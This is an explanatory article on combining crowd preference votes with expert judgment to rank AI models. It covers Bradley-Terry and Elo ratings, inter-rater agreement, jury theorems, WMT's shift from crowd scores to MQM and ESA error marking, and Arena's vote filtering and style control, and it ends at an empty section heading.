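# Combining expert judgment with crowd preference votes in evaluating AI outputs

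## How human judgments become rankings of AI models

Developers, buyers and researchers often compare AI models by asking people to judge their outputs. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which model produced which, and says which is better. This is called a pairwise comparison, or a "battle" on voting platforms. A statistical formula turns thousands of these choices into one score per model, and a public ranking by score is called a leaderboard. The judges may be members of the public or specialists in the subject. These two groups often prefer different outputs, so the ranking depends on who judges.

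Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to preserve green beans in jars using a pot of boiling water. Answer A advises against it in three sentences, explaining that green beans are low in acid and boiling water is not hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, and recommends a pressure canner instead. Answer B is a friendly recipe with headings, a shopping list and a boiling time of three hours. A voter who has never canned anything may well pick B, because it seems to help while A seems to refuse and call for new equipment. A food scientist would pick A, even if they found it rather curt, because following B could poison a family.

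A crowd vote here means a preference from a member of the public or a paid non-specialist whose knowledge of the subject nobody has checked. Expert judgment means a preference, score or error mark from someone with verified training or professional experience in the subject of the output. Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the best-known voting platform, uses it for graduate students at UC Berkeley, while a medical study may use it for licensed physicians. Crowds are mixed too, and may include specialists such as food scientists, but nobody knows which votes are theirs.

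### From choices to scores

Chiang and colleagues asked voters to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten, because so many different voters were unlikely to apply the same rubric, meaning a written list of criteria for grading an output. One voter might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but they don't need a common scale to choose between two answers.

Marks also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena on AI models whose versions never changed. Besides choosing a winner, voters can press "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict. Across fourteen pairs of models that came up often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content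 and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared within the same voters over time. People had become harder to please, but they hadn't changed their minds about which model was better, since through 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept a steady share of the votes that named a winner.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboards, implements it. Each AI model gets a positive number, its strength, and the chance that X beats Y is X's share of the two strengths added together:

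P(X beats Y) = strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

The predicted chance that a model with strength 4 beats a model with strength 2 is 4/6, or 67%. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling every strength doesn't change the predictions.

Here is a case small enough to work by hand, with three AI models and 300 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
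|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 200 | 100 |
| Y against Z | 200 | 100 |
| X against Z | 240 | 60 |

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out Zermelo's procedure for finding the strengths. Every strength starts at 1. For each of a model's opponents, the procedure divides the number of votes in that pairing by the sum of the two current strengths. The model's new strength is its total wins divided by the sum of these results. X won 440 votes in all, so its new strength is 440 ÷ (300/2 + 300/2), or 1.47. Y won 300 and stays at 1. Z won 160 and falls to 0.53. X is now 2.75 times as strong as Z. A second round raises that ratio to 3.5, and further rounds bring the three strengths ever closer to 4 : 2 : 1.

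Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 are the end point because the rule returns them unchanged. For X it gives 440 ÷ (300/6 + 300/5) = 440 ÷ 110 = 4, for Y 300 ÷ 150 = 2, and for Z 160 ÷ 160 = 1. The predicted win rates of 67%, 67% and 80% match the shares in the table exactly. Real votes don't fit this neatly, in which case the procedure finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Leaderboards do not print strengths. They print ratings on a scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models build, has the formula in full:

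P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating of X − rating of Y)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or 91%. In the example each doubling of strength is worth 120 points, so if Z stands at 1000, Y has 1120 and X has 1241. On *DSArena* (2026), a ranking of AI agents for data science, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points. That is odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68 wins in 100. Gaps at the top of a general leaderboard can be much smaller. According to Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, only 50 points separated the first AI model on Arena from the fiftieth in early May 2026. By the formula, the first would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time. (The paper puts it at 53%, which is the result if one uses the number *e* in place of 10.)

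Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which change after every game and so give recent games more weight. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the platform, argued for switching to Bradley-Terry because a fixed AI model, unlike a chess player, does not improve with time. Since the switch, the order of the votes has not affected the ratings. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

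The formula can fail on small samples, and expert panels are usually small. If three food scientists prefer one AI model in every comparison, the formula cannot give that model a finite strength, because a higher value always fits the votes better. According to Fang and colleagues, a finite answer exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the AI models into two sets, some model in each set has beaten some model in the other. A common solution is to add a mild starting assumption about the ratings, as when *ArtifactArena* assumes that they are spread around 1000 with a standard deviation of 800.

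Bradley-Terry also fails when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank X over Y over Z, a third rank Y over Z over X, and a third rank Z over X over Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Each voter is consistent, but Bradley-Terry assigns only one score per AI model, so it can't represent the differences between the groups. It gives all three models equal ratings and predicts an even split for every pair.

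### How often two judges agree

It is unfair to blame the crowd for departing from expert opinion without knowing how often experts agree with each other. Inter-rater agreement is how often two people judging the same items give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal.

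| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The doctors agree on 6 + 11 = 17 of the 20 traces, a raw agreement of 85%. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The first doctor labels 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, for a total of 52%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Papers often describe ranges of kappa in words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for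 0.61 to 0.80. These cut-offs are a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, uses them but notes that they are arbitrary.

Raw agreement makes judges look more reliable than they are when nearly every verdict falls in one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reviewed the same 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was only 0.027. The raters ticked the same box almost every time, so chance alone would have produced nearly all of the agreement.

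Raw agreement can also mislead when one AI model is much better than the other. Two of the graduate students in the study by Chiang and colleagues judged battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they agreed 79.4% of the time. But one preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% of battles and the other in 89.4%, so they would agree about 76% of the time by chance. If every verdict is treated as a choice between two options, kappa is only about 0.15. The crowd voters agreed with the second student in 83.1% of these battles, more often than the first student did. When GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B, the students agreed with each other more often (89.8%) than the crowd agreed with either of them (72.8% and 77.8%).

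Neither measure shows who is right. Two voters who both fall for the three-hour bean recipe agree perfectly.

### Why the two groups differ

At least four different things can separate a crowd's preference from a specialist's, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the difference is random error. A voter skims, clicks the wrong button, or has no preference and picks an answer anyway. Such mistakes differ from voter to voter and cancel out as votes are added. Experts make them too, but a panel of three is too small to average them out well, so the crowd has the advantage on random error.

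Missing knowledge, unlike carelessness, can create a shared bias, which is an error or taste that most voters in a group have in common and that adding votes does not remove. If one voter has never heard that botulism spores survive boiling, the next probably hasn't either. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd voters agreed with the students somewhat less than the students agreed with each other, and attributed most of that gap to crowd voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems, because the students were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Crowd voters with the same instructions and patience might have caught the same errors, so the study can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of effort.

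People can also know the same facts and want different things. Two answers about canning might both be correct, with one explaining every step to a beginner and the other giving only the pressure and time. The beginner will want the first and the food scientist may want the second, and neither is mistaken. Chiang and colleagues saw this among their students, who disagreed in about 10% to 20% of battles, mostly on prompts with no single right answer. Collecting more crowd votes would measure the crowd's preferences more precisely but would not bring them closer to the specialist's.

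The growing severity that Chen and colleagues measured is also a shared shift, so more votes would not average it out. It did not change the ranking because it affected both answers in a pair equally. A shared liking for headings and shopping lists does bias the scores, because it favors one answer over the other.

Finally, the groups may not have judged the same prompts. On an open platform voters write their own, and Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. In a small experiment in the same paper, another AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, a lead of about 585 points on the rating scale, and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations, a lead of about 23 points. A crowd that asks about films and a panel that asks for code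 could therefore produce very different gaps between the same two AI models, even if they would agree on every answer. A fair comparison of crowd and experts needs both groups to judge the same outputs.

### Why more votes do not settle the matter

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem, an argument for trusting large crowds to choose correctly between two options. If each voter is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 1,001 voters is right more than 99.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* describes a plot for voters who are right only 50.5% of the time. Their majority also approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly, and with 9,999 voters it is right about 84% of the time.

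Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury theorems* that these results often rest on two premises, that voters are competent and that they are independent. Without competence, the majority can be less reliable than a single voter. If each voter is independently right 45% of the time, only slightly worse than a coin flip, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. This would happen with the bean recipe if B's polish won over just 55 of every 100 voters.

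Failures of independence are harder to notice. Suppose 30% of prompts draw an answer with a hidden factual error, and voters pick the right answer 30% of the time on those prompts and 80% of the time on the rest. The average voter is then right on 65% of prompts, well above half. But a large majority will be right on nearly all the easy prompts and almost none of the hard ones, where a specialist would have helped, so its accuracy tops out at 70%. Going from one voter to a thousand adds five percentage points, and going from a thousand to a million adds nothing.

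Adding some experts to the pool hardly changes the result if every vote counts equally. If 10,000 crowd votes go 60% to answer B and 200 expert votes go 80% to answer A, B still gets about 59% of the combined vote.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Experts | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Together | 4,160 | 6,040 | 59% |

If every vote in the example compares the same two AI models, the crowd's votes alone put B's model 70 points ahead, and the pooled votes put it 65 points ahead. The experts' votes alone put A's model 241 points ahead. With 200 expert votes, the margin of error on their 80% preference for A is about six percentage points either way, which is too small to explain their result. Yet the pooled ranking doesn't show that the experts disagreed with the crowd.

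Moondra and colleagues argue that something like this happens on Arena with groups of ordinary voters. They analyzed about 89,000 votes on 52 AI models in 116 languages and described the single overall ranking as a mixture of "coherent but conflicting subpopulations". One of their arguments is that most votes for a winner cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. This is weak evidence on its own, because votes can cancel without any subpopulations. In the three-model example, X's 200 to 100 win over Y already cancels 200 of the 300 votes. Their better evidence is that rankings within one language or language family separate the AI models far more sharply than the overall ranking does, and more sharply than rankings from random groups of votes. Grok-4 is in the top five overall but last of the 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.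 Some of the groups are small, with a minimum of only 50 votes, so single placings like that one deserve caution. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether speakers of different languages want different things or whether the AI models write some languages worse than others.

In the pooling example, experts would need 3,334 votes at the same 80% to overturn the crowd's result. The organizer could instead count each of the 200 existing expert votes about 17 times, or estimate a separate weight for every voter. The right weight depends on why the groups differ. If the crowd missed a botulism risk, 17 may be too low. If the food scientists just prefer short answers, there is little reason to weight their votes above 1.

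## Machine translation: crowd scores and professional translators

Machine translation researchers found that crowds and experts judged translations differently before chatbots had leaderboards, and they changed their evaluation method as a result. Their main contest is WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now a yearly conference. The organizers release new texts, universities and companies submit their systems' translations, and human raters decide the ranking.

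### Scores from 0 to 100

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) recount in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that the contestants were the raters in the first WMT contest, and they marked translations on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked translations against each other. In 2017 WMT adopted direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100.

By 2020, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators to rate translations out of English, checking each one against the original. For translations into English, it used crowd workers, who saw a human translation in place of the original and so didn't need to know the foreign language. WMT threw out scores from raters who failed its quality checks and averaged the rest. Since some raters are harsher than others, it also published a standardized score, which measures how far a score lies above or below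 that rater's own average, in units of the rater's standard deviation.

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, because bilingual crowd workers had given the two similar scores. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the studies supporting crowd raters had tested older, weaker systems and might not hold for newer ones. Almost anyone can tell that a system is worse if it garbles every third sentence, but once every translation reads smoothly, raters can find most of the remaining errors only by checking the meaning.

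### Marking errors instead

The professional alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which two EU projects developed between 2012 and 2018. A translator highlights each error and labels it by type and severity. The main types are accuracy (such as a mistranslation or an omission), fluency (such as grammar or spelling), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may mislead the reader about the meaning, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. The translator gives no overall score. A formula adds up penalty points, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues used these weights:

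| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to pick out single errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of personal preference | 0 |

A segment is one or a few sentences, and translators mark at most its five worst errors, so 25 is also the maximum score. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart. This choice doesn't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

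In an invented example, a notice on a German doctor's door reads "Die Praxis bleibt bis einschließlich Freitag geschlossen", meaning that the office stays closed up to and including Friday. Translation A is "The doctor's office is closed until Friday." Translation B is "The doctor's office remains closed until Friday inclusively .", with a stray space before the period.

Suppose three crowd workers score A at 95, 90 and 85, and B at 80, 70 and 75. A has the higher average, 90 to 75. If the first worker's scores average 85 with a standard deviation of 10, that worker's standardized scores are +1.0 for A and −0.5 for B, which also favor A.

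A translator using MQM would notice that A leaves out "einschließlich" ("inclusive"). Patients who turn up on Friday will find the door locked, so this is a major error worth 5 penalty points. B has an awkward phrase (1 point) and a punctuation slip (0.1), for a total of 1.1, so B wins. If a second translator calls the omission minor, A's average falls to 3, and B still wins.

### The re-evaluation of WMT 2020

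Freitag and colleagues at Google applied MQM to WMT 2020 translations from English to German (1,418 segments) and from Chinese to English (2,000 segments). They compared ten sets of translations in each direction. Humans wrote three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machines produced the rest. Six professional translators per direction marked errors with the whole document in view, and three of them worked on each segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate pool of professionals scored the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

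Both groups of professionals placed every human translation above every machine. On MQM the weakest human translation into German had 1.41 penalty points per segment, and the best machine had 2.02. For Chinese to English the figures were 3.62 and 5.03. The other rankings were less kind to the humans:

| Human translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
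| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | not scored | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Linguists produced the paraphrased translation by rewording an existing one as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. WMT's German raters, who were researchers and translators, ranked it last, while crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That preference would be a shared bias, but it can't fully explain the last-place ranking, which didn't come from crowd workers.

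Machines moved too. In Chinese to English, the system from DiDi fell from second in WMT's ranking to ninth on MQM. One can compare whole rankings by taking every pair of entries and counting how often a ranking reverses the MQM order. The published rankings give these counts:

| Ranking | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 16 of 45 pairs reversed | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
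| Professionals, 0–6 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

For Chinese to English, WMT's ranking agreed with the MQM ranking no better than a random one would. Professional translators using a plain rating scale nearly reproduced the MQM ranking, so who rated the translations seems to have mattered more than whether they marked errors. The comparison is imperfect, because each segment had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. In German, though, even the crowd came close to the MQM ranking. WMT's own German raters did worse than the crowd, perhaps because they left an average of only 0.47 usable ratings per segment and rated different documents for different systems.

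Under MQM, machine translations into German received about four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translations did, while human translations received more for adding things that were not in the original. The professionals still differed in how harshly they scored. In Chinese to English, the harshest averaged 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Each professional judged all ten versions of a document, so their harshness affected every system alike.

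The study also tested automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations without human raters. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Among the German machine systems, the average metric reached 0.64 against MQM, while WMT's human scores reached 0.33. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.44 and 0.29, though with eight systems the average metric's result could easily be chance. When the comparison included human translations, the metrics' average fell to 0.12 and 0.16 respectively, because they did not rank the human translations above the machine ones.

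### Error Span Annotation and later contests

MQM is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, all from trained professionals. WMT also covers many other languages.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposed a compromise, known as ESA. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. In the doctor's notice, an annotator would mark the missing word in A as major and might then give A 50 and B 85. ESA was 32% faster than MQM, needed no training in MQM's categories, and produced higher agreement, both between annotators and when the same person repeated the task. Calculating the score from the marked errors alone gave worse results than also asking annotators for a final score.

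Scores given without marking errors can be very noisy, even from trained raters. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points, as large as the gap between A and B in the crowd example.

WMT used ESA with professional translators in 2024, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). In 2025 it used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The 2025 annotators included professional translators, linguists, researchers and students. For six languages, WMT went back to using crowd workers, but it selected bilingual native speakers who had performed well on a paid crowdsourcing platform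 and had them look for errors.

The 2025 results complicate the lesson of 2021. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16. The languages differ from those in the earlier study, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human translations contain errors too. Automatic metrics did badly this time, ranking one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in nearly every language pair when human annotators usually placed it lower. Its developers had used similar metrics as the training signal, and a metric that is more accurate than a careless crowd can become unreliable once developers train systems to score well on it.

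WMT (2026) planned to use "contrastive" evaluation that year, showing annotators several translations side by side. It also planned to have people judge nearly all submitted systems, instead of using automatic scores to select which ones they would see. The conference took place in November, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organizers' report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper by contestants in a related task, confirms that the human reference judgments for part of that task came from contrastive ESA.

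In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method with professional translators on English to Japanese. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered the others' scores, but only by about half a point. The human translation ranked third of ten when annotators saw three translations at once and fifth when they saw one. It had ranked first in the official 2025 contest, on a test set that included the same texts. So panels of professionals can also disagree about whether a human or a machine translates better.

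### What error marks may miss

In 2025, literary texts received higher scores than any other kind of text, and Kocmi and colleagues raised the concern that a translation can be free of errors and still be dull. One explanation for the high scores is that the organizers selected news and social media posts for difficulty but did not do so for the stories. The other is that annotators who look for errors may reward a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

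Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human*, had 15 avid readers compare published human translations with AI translations of the openings of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels. After reading about 8,000 words of each version, the readers preferred the human one in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772, a clear preference. They found the human translations more immersive and natural, and one reader called the AI's work "translation for dummies". Every automatic metric in the study scored the AI translations higher.

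This is good evidence that metrics miss something in fiction. It is weaker evidence against error marking by professionals, since the study did not compare the readers' choices with professional error marks. The readers also chose between two English texts, so their choices don't show which translation is more faithful to the original. A reader with no German would probably prefer the smoother translation of the notice on the doctor's door, even though it is wrong about Friday.

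ESA partly answers the objection because its final score can reflect qualities that error marks miss. Another answer is to mark good passages as well as bad ones. For WMT 2025, a researcher with translation experience marked both in nine Serbian versions of 40 documents, giving "rewards" to passages that kept the meaning but sounded completely natural. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, earned the most rewards, on 5.67% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. But GemTrans also had errors in 9.6% of its words. When the researcher counted both rewards and errors, Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation were the top three, ahead of GemTrans.

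## Arena: public votes and the expert category

Unlike WMT, which chooses its raters, Arena lets anyone vote. It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous AI models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

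Arena does not check what its visitors know. People vote on answers to their own prompts, so whoever asks about tax law judges the answer, whether they are an accountant or someone who needs help with their own tax return.

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. By June 2026 the total had passed 10 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena is now a company, and in October 2026 it announced an investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. Its revenue, about $100 million a year as of June, comes from selling detailed analyses of its users' judgments to AI developers, including some that it ranks, and to other businesses.

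LMArena does not count every vote. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform tightened two filters in July 2025. One discards most copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. The other drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 it also began to drop votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

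Chiang and colleagues had tested an early version of that last filter. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same two AI models and adds up how surprising they are. The team hand-picked 25 users who typed gibberish or repeated themselves, and 25 normal ones. A strict setting caught 13 of the bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user, while a looser setting caught 21 and wrongly flagged eight. In principle, the test could also flag a specialist who keeps disagreeing with the public for good reasons.

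### The 2024 check against graduate students

Chiang and colleagues compared crowd voters with Berkeley graduate students, who served as the experts. They randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't see the models' names.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and first student agree | Crowd and second student agree | Students agree with each other |
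|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The paper cited these figures as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Ignoring ties, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with the students in about 89% and 87% of the Llama battles, and in about 83% and 89% of the others. The crowd agreed with the students less often than that in all four comparisons.

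The crowd's overall result is more reliable than its individual votes. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, which is a lead of 254 points on the rating scale. The lead was 370 and 329 points in the students' votes. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was 203 points in the crowd's votes and 269 and 370 in the students'. The crowd therefore got the order right but understated the gaps, as random error would cause it to do.

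This evidence is now old, and there are good reasons not to extend it to specialized prompts or current AI models. The battles came from ordinary traffic, and the students were not specialists in the prompts' subjects. A few minutes with a search engine may be enough to check a date, but not a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease. Chiang and colleagues themselves warned that data from a chat website might not reflect specialized domains.

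The gaps between AI models have also shrunk. With a 200-point gap, voters can miss many errors and still get the order right. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of battles, and a slight shared preference for the other model's style could reverse that lead. The 2024 check tested only easy pairings, so it can't show whether crowds and experts would agree on close ones.

### Careless votes and rising standards

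In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025), Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal found that a model can move by up to five places on a leaderboard if 10% of votes come from people who don't care or who want to promote a particular model.

How much bad votes distort the ranking depends on the voters' motive. Suppose one AI model truly beats another 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 70 points. If a tenth of the voters flip a coin, its win rate falls to 59% and its lead to 63 points. Careless voting that affects all models equally shrinks the gaps between them but mostly preserves their order. Now suppose two models are equal, but a tenth of the voters always pick the first because they recognize its style and like the company. The first model then wins 55% of battles and leads by 35 points, which is most of the gap between Arena's first and fiftieth models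 in early May 2026.

The crowd is also smaller than the number of votes suggests. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of the votes they analyzed came from the most active 1% of voter identifiers, which are derived from network addresses. They also cite 2026 research in which removing a handful of votes changed which AI model ranked first.

The finding that voters became harder to please holds for newcomers too. With each later month of arrival, a newcomer's first vote on the same pair of unchanged models was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Newcomers must have picked up their higher standards outside Arena, presumably from using better AI. Across the whole platform, the share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model improved by 245 rating points.

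The order of the models did not change during this drift, but the gaps between their ratings may have. If a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, harsher voters push the ratings closer together. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner, and the share of votes that name a winner falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop that Chen and colleagues estimate for the first eight months of 2024. The stronger model's lead would then fall from 83 to 66 points, even though neither the models nor anyone's preferences had changed.

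The drift also makes it risky to compare an expert panel's "unacceptable" verdicts from one year with the crowd's from another. Chen and colleagues propose a correction that uses unchanged models as a fixed reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from battles between other models and subtracted it from that model's results. This cut the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

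### Style control

If voters like long answers with headings, AI models that write that way will rise on the leaderboard. Arena addresses this with style control, which statistically removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the scores.

It works by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Normally the predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings. With style control, it depends on an adjusted gap:

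adjusted gap = rating of A − rating of B + *a* × (difference in length) + *b* × (difference in formatting)

The differences are between the two answers in a particular battle, such as how many more words or headings A's answer has. A computer then finds the ratings and the values of *a* and *b* that together make the observed votes most probable. The leaderboard shows only the ratings, which estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

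This invented example has two AI models and 1,000 battles, and length matters only in terms of which answer is longer.

| Longer answer | Battles | X wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Y's | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

X wins 58% of the time against Y, so the plain Bradley-Terry model rates X 56 points higher. But whichever of the two writes the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and X leads only because it usually writes more. Adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model attributes 70 points to having the longer answer and gives X and Y equal ratings.

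Arena uses the same method for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. The right terms vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena dropped style control from its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

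The weakness of this method is that it measures what correlates with winning, which may not be what causes it. In *DSArena*, people compare data analyses that AI agents have made for them, and reports with more words won 68.3% of the time. But when the researchers fitted nine features together with the identity of the models, word count had no clear effect, while figures, tables and running time did. Adjusting for word count alone would therefore have attributed the wins to the wrong feature. A report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning, equivalent to a 90-point lead.

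Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. A safe answer about canning needs more words than "boil for three hours", and a voter may prefer it for the safety advice, but the calculation can attribute part of that preference to length. Style control also doesn't catch factual errors. The three-hour bean recipe would be just as dangerous without its headings and shopping list. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines votes with factual accuracy, which addresses such errors more directly.

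### When the better-looking report is the worse one

*DSArena* also provides limited evidence of how people vote when one report is better presented and the other is more correct. The platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, who supplied their own data and questions. The researchers had three AI models judge 500 of the pairs that users had voted on. In 37 of these pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct.

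| Judge | Chose the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Human voters | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |

In one pair, the task was a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death. The user chose the report with the stronger charts. All three AI judges chose the other, and two credited it with handling people whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended. They also noted that it did not treat "no significant difference" as proof that two groups are the same. A trained statistician would care about both points, but most other people would not know to check them.

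The table is weak evidence that pretty charts mislead human voters. The human figure is 15 out of 37, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the voters may have done no worse than a coin flip. The AI judges, rather than a statistician, decided which report was more correct, so it is unsurprising that they usually chose that report. AI judges also have biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, and GPT-5.6 Luna was both a judge and a contestant on *DSArena*.

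When users gave reasons for their votes, they chose "more complete" in 60.9% of those votes and "more accurate" in 48.5%. Claude Opus 5 led both the overall ranking and the ranking from votes for completeness, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes for accuracy. Nobody checked the users' opinions about accuracy, but a buyer who cares mainly about correct numbers might still reasonably consider models other than the overall winner.

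### Arena Expert and the occupational categories

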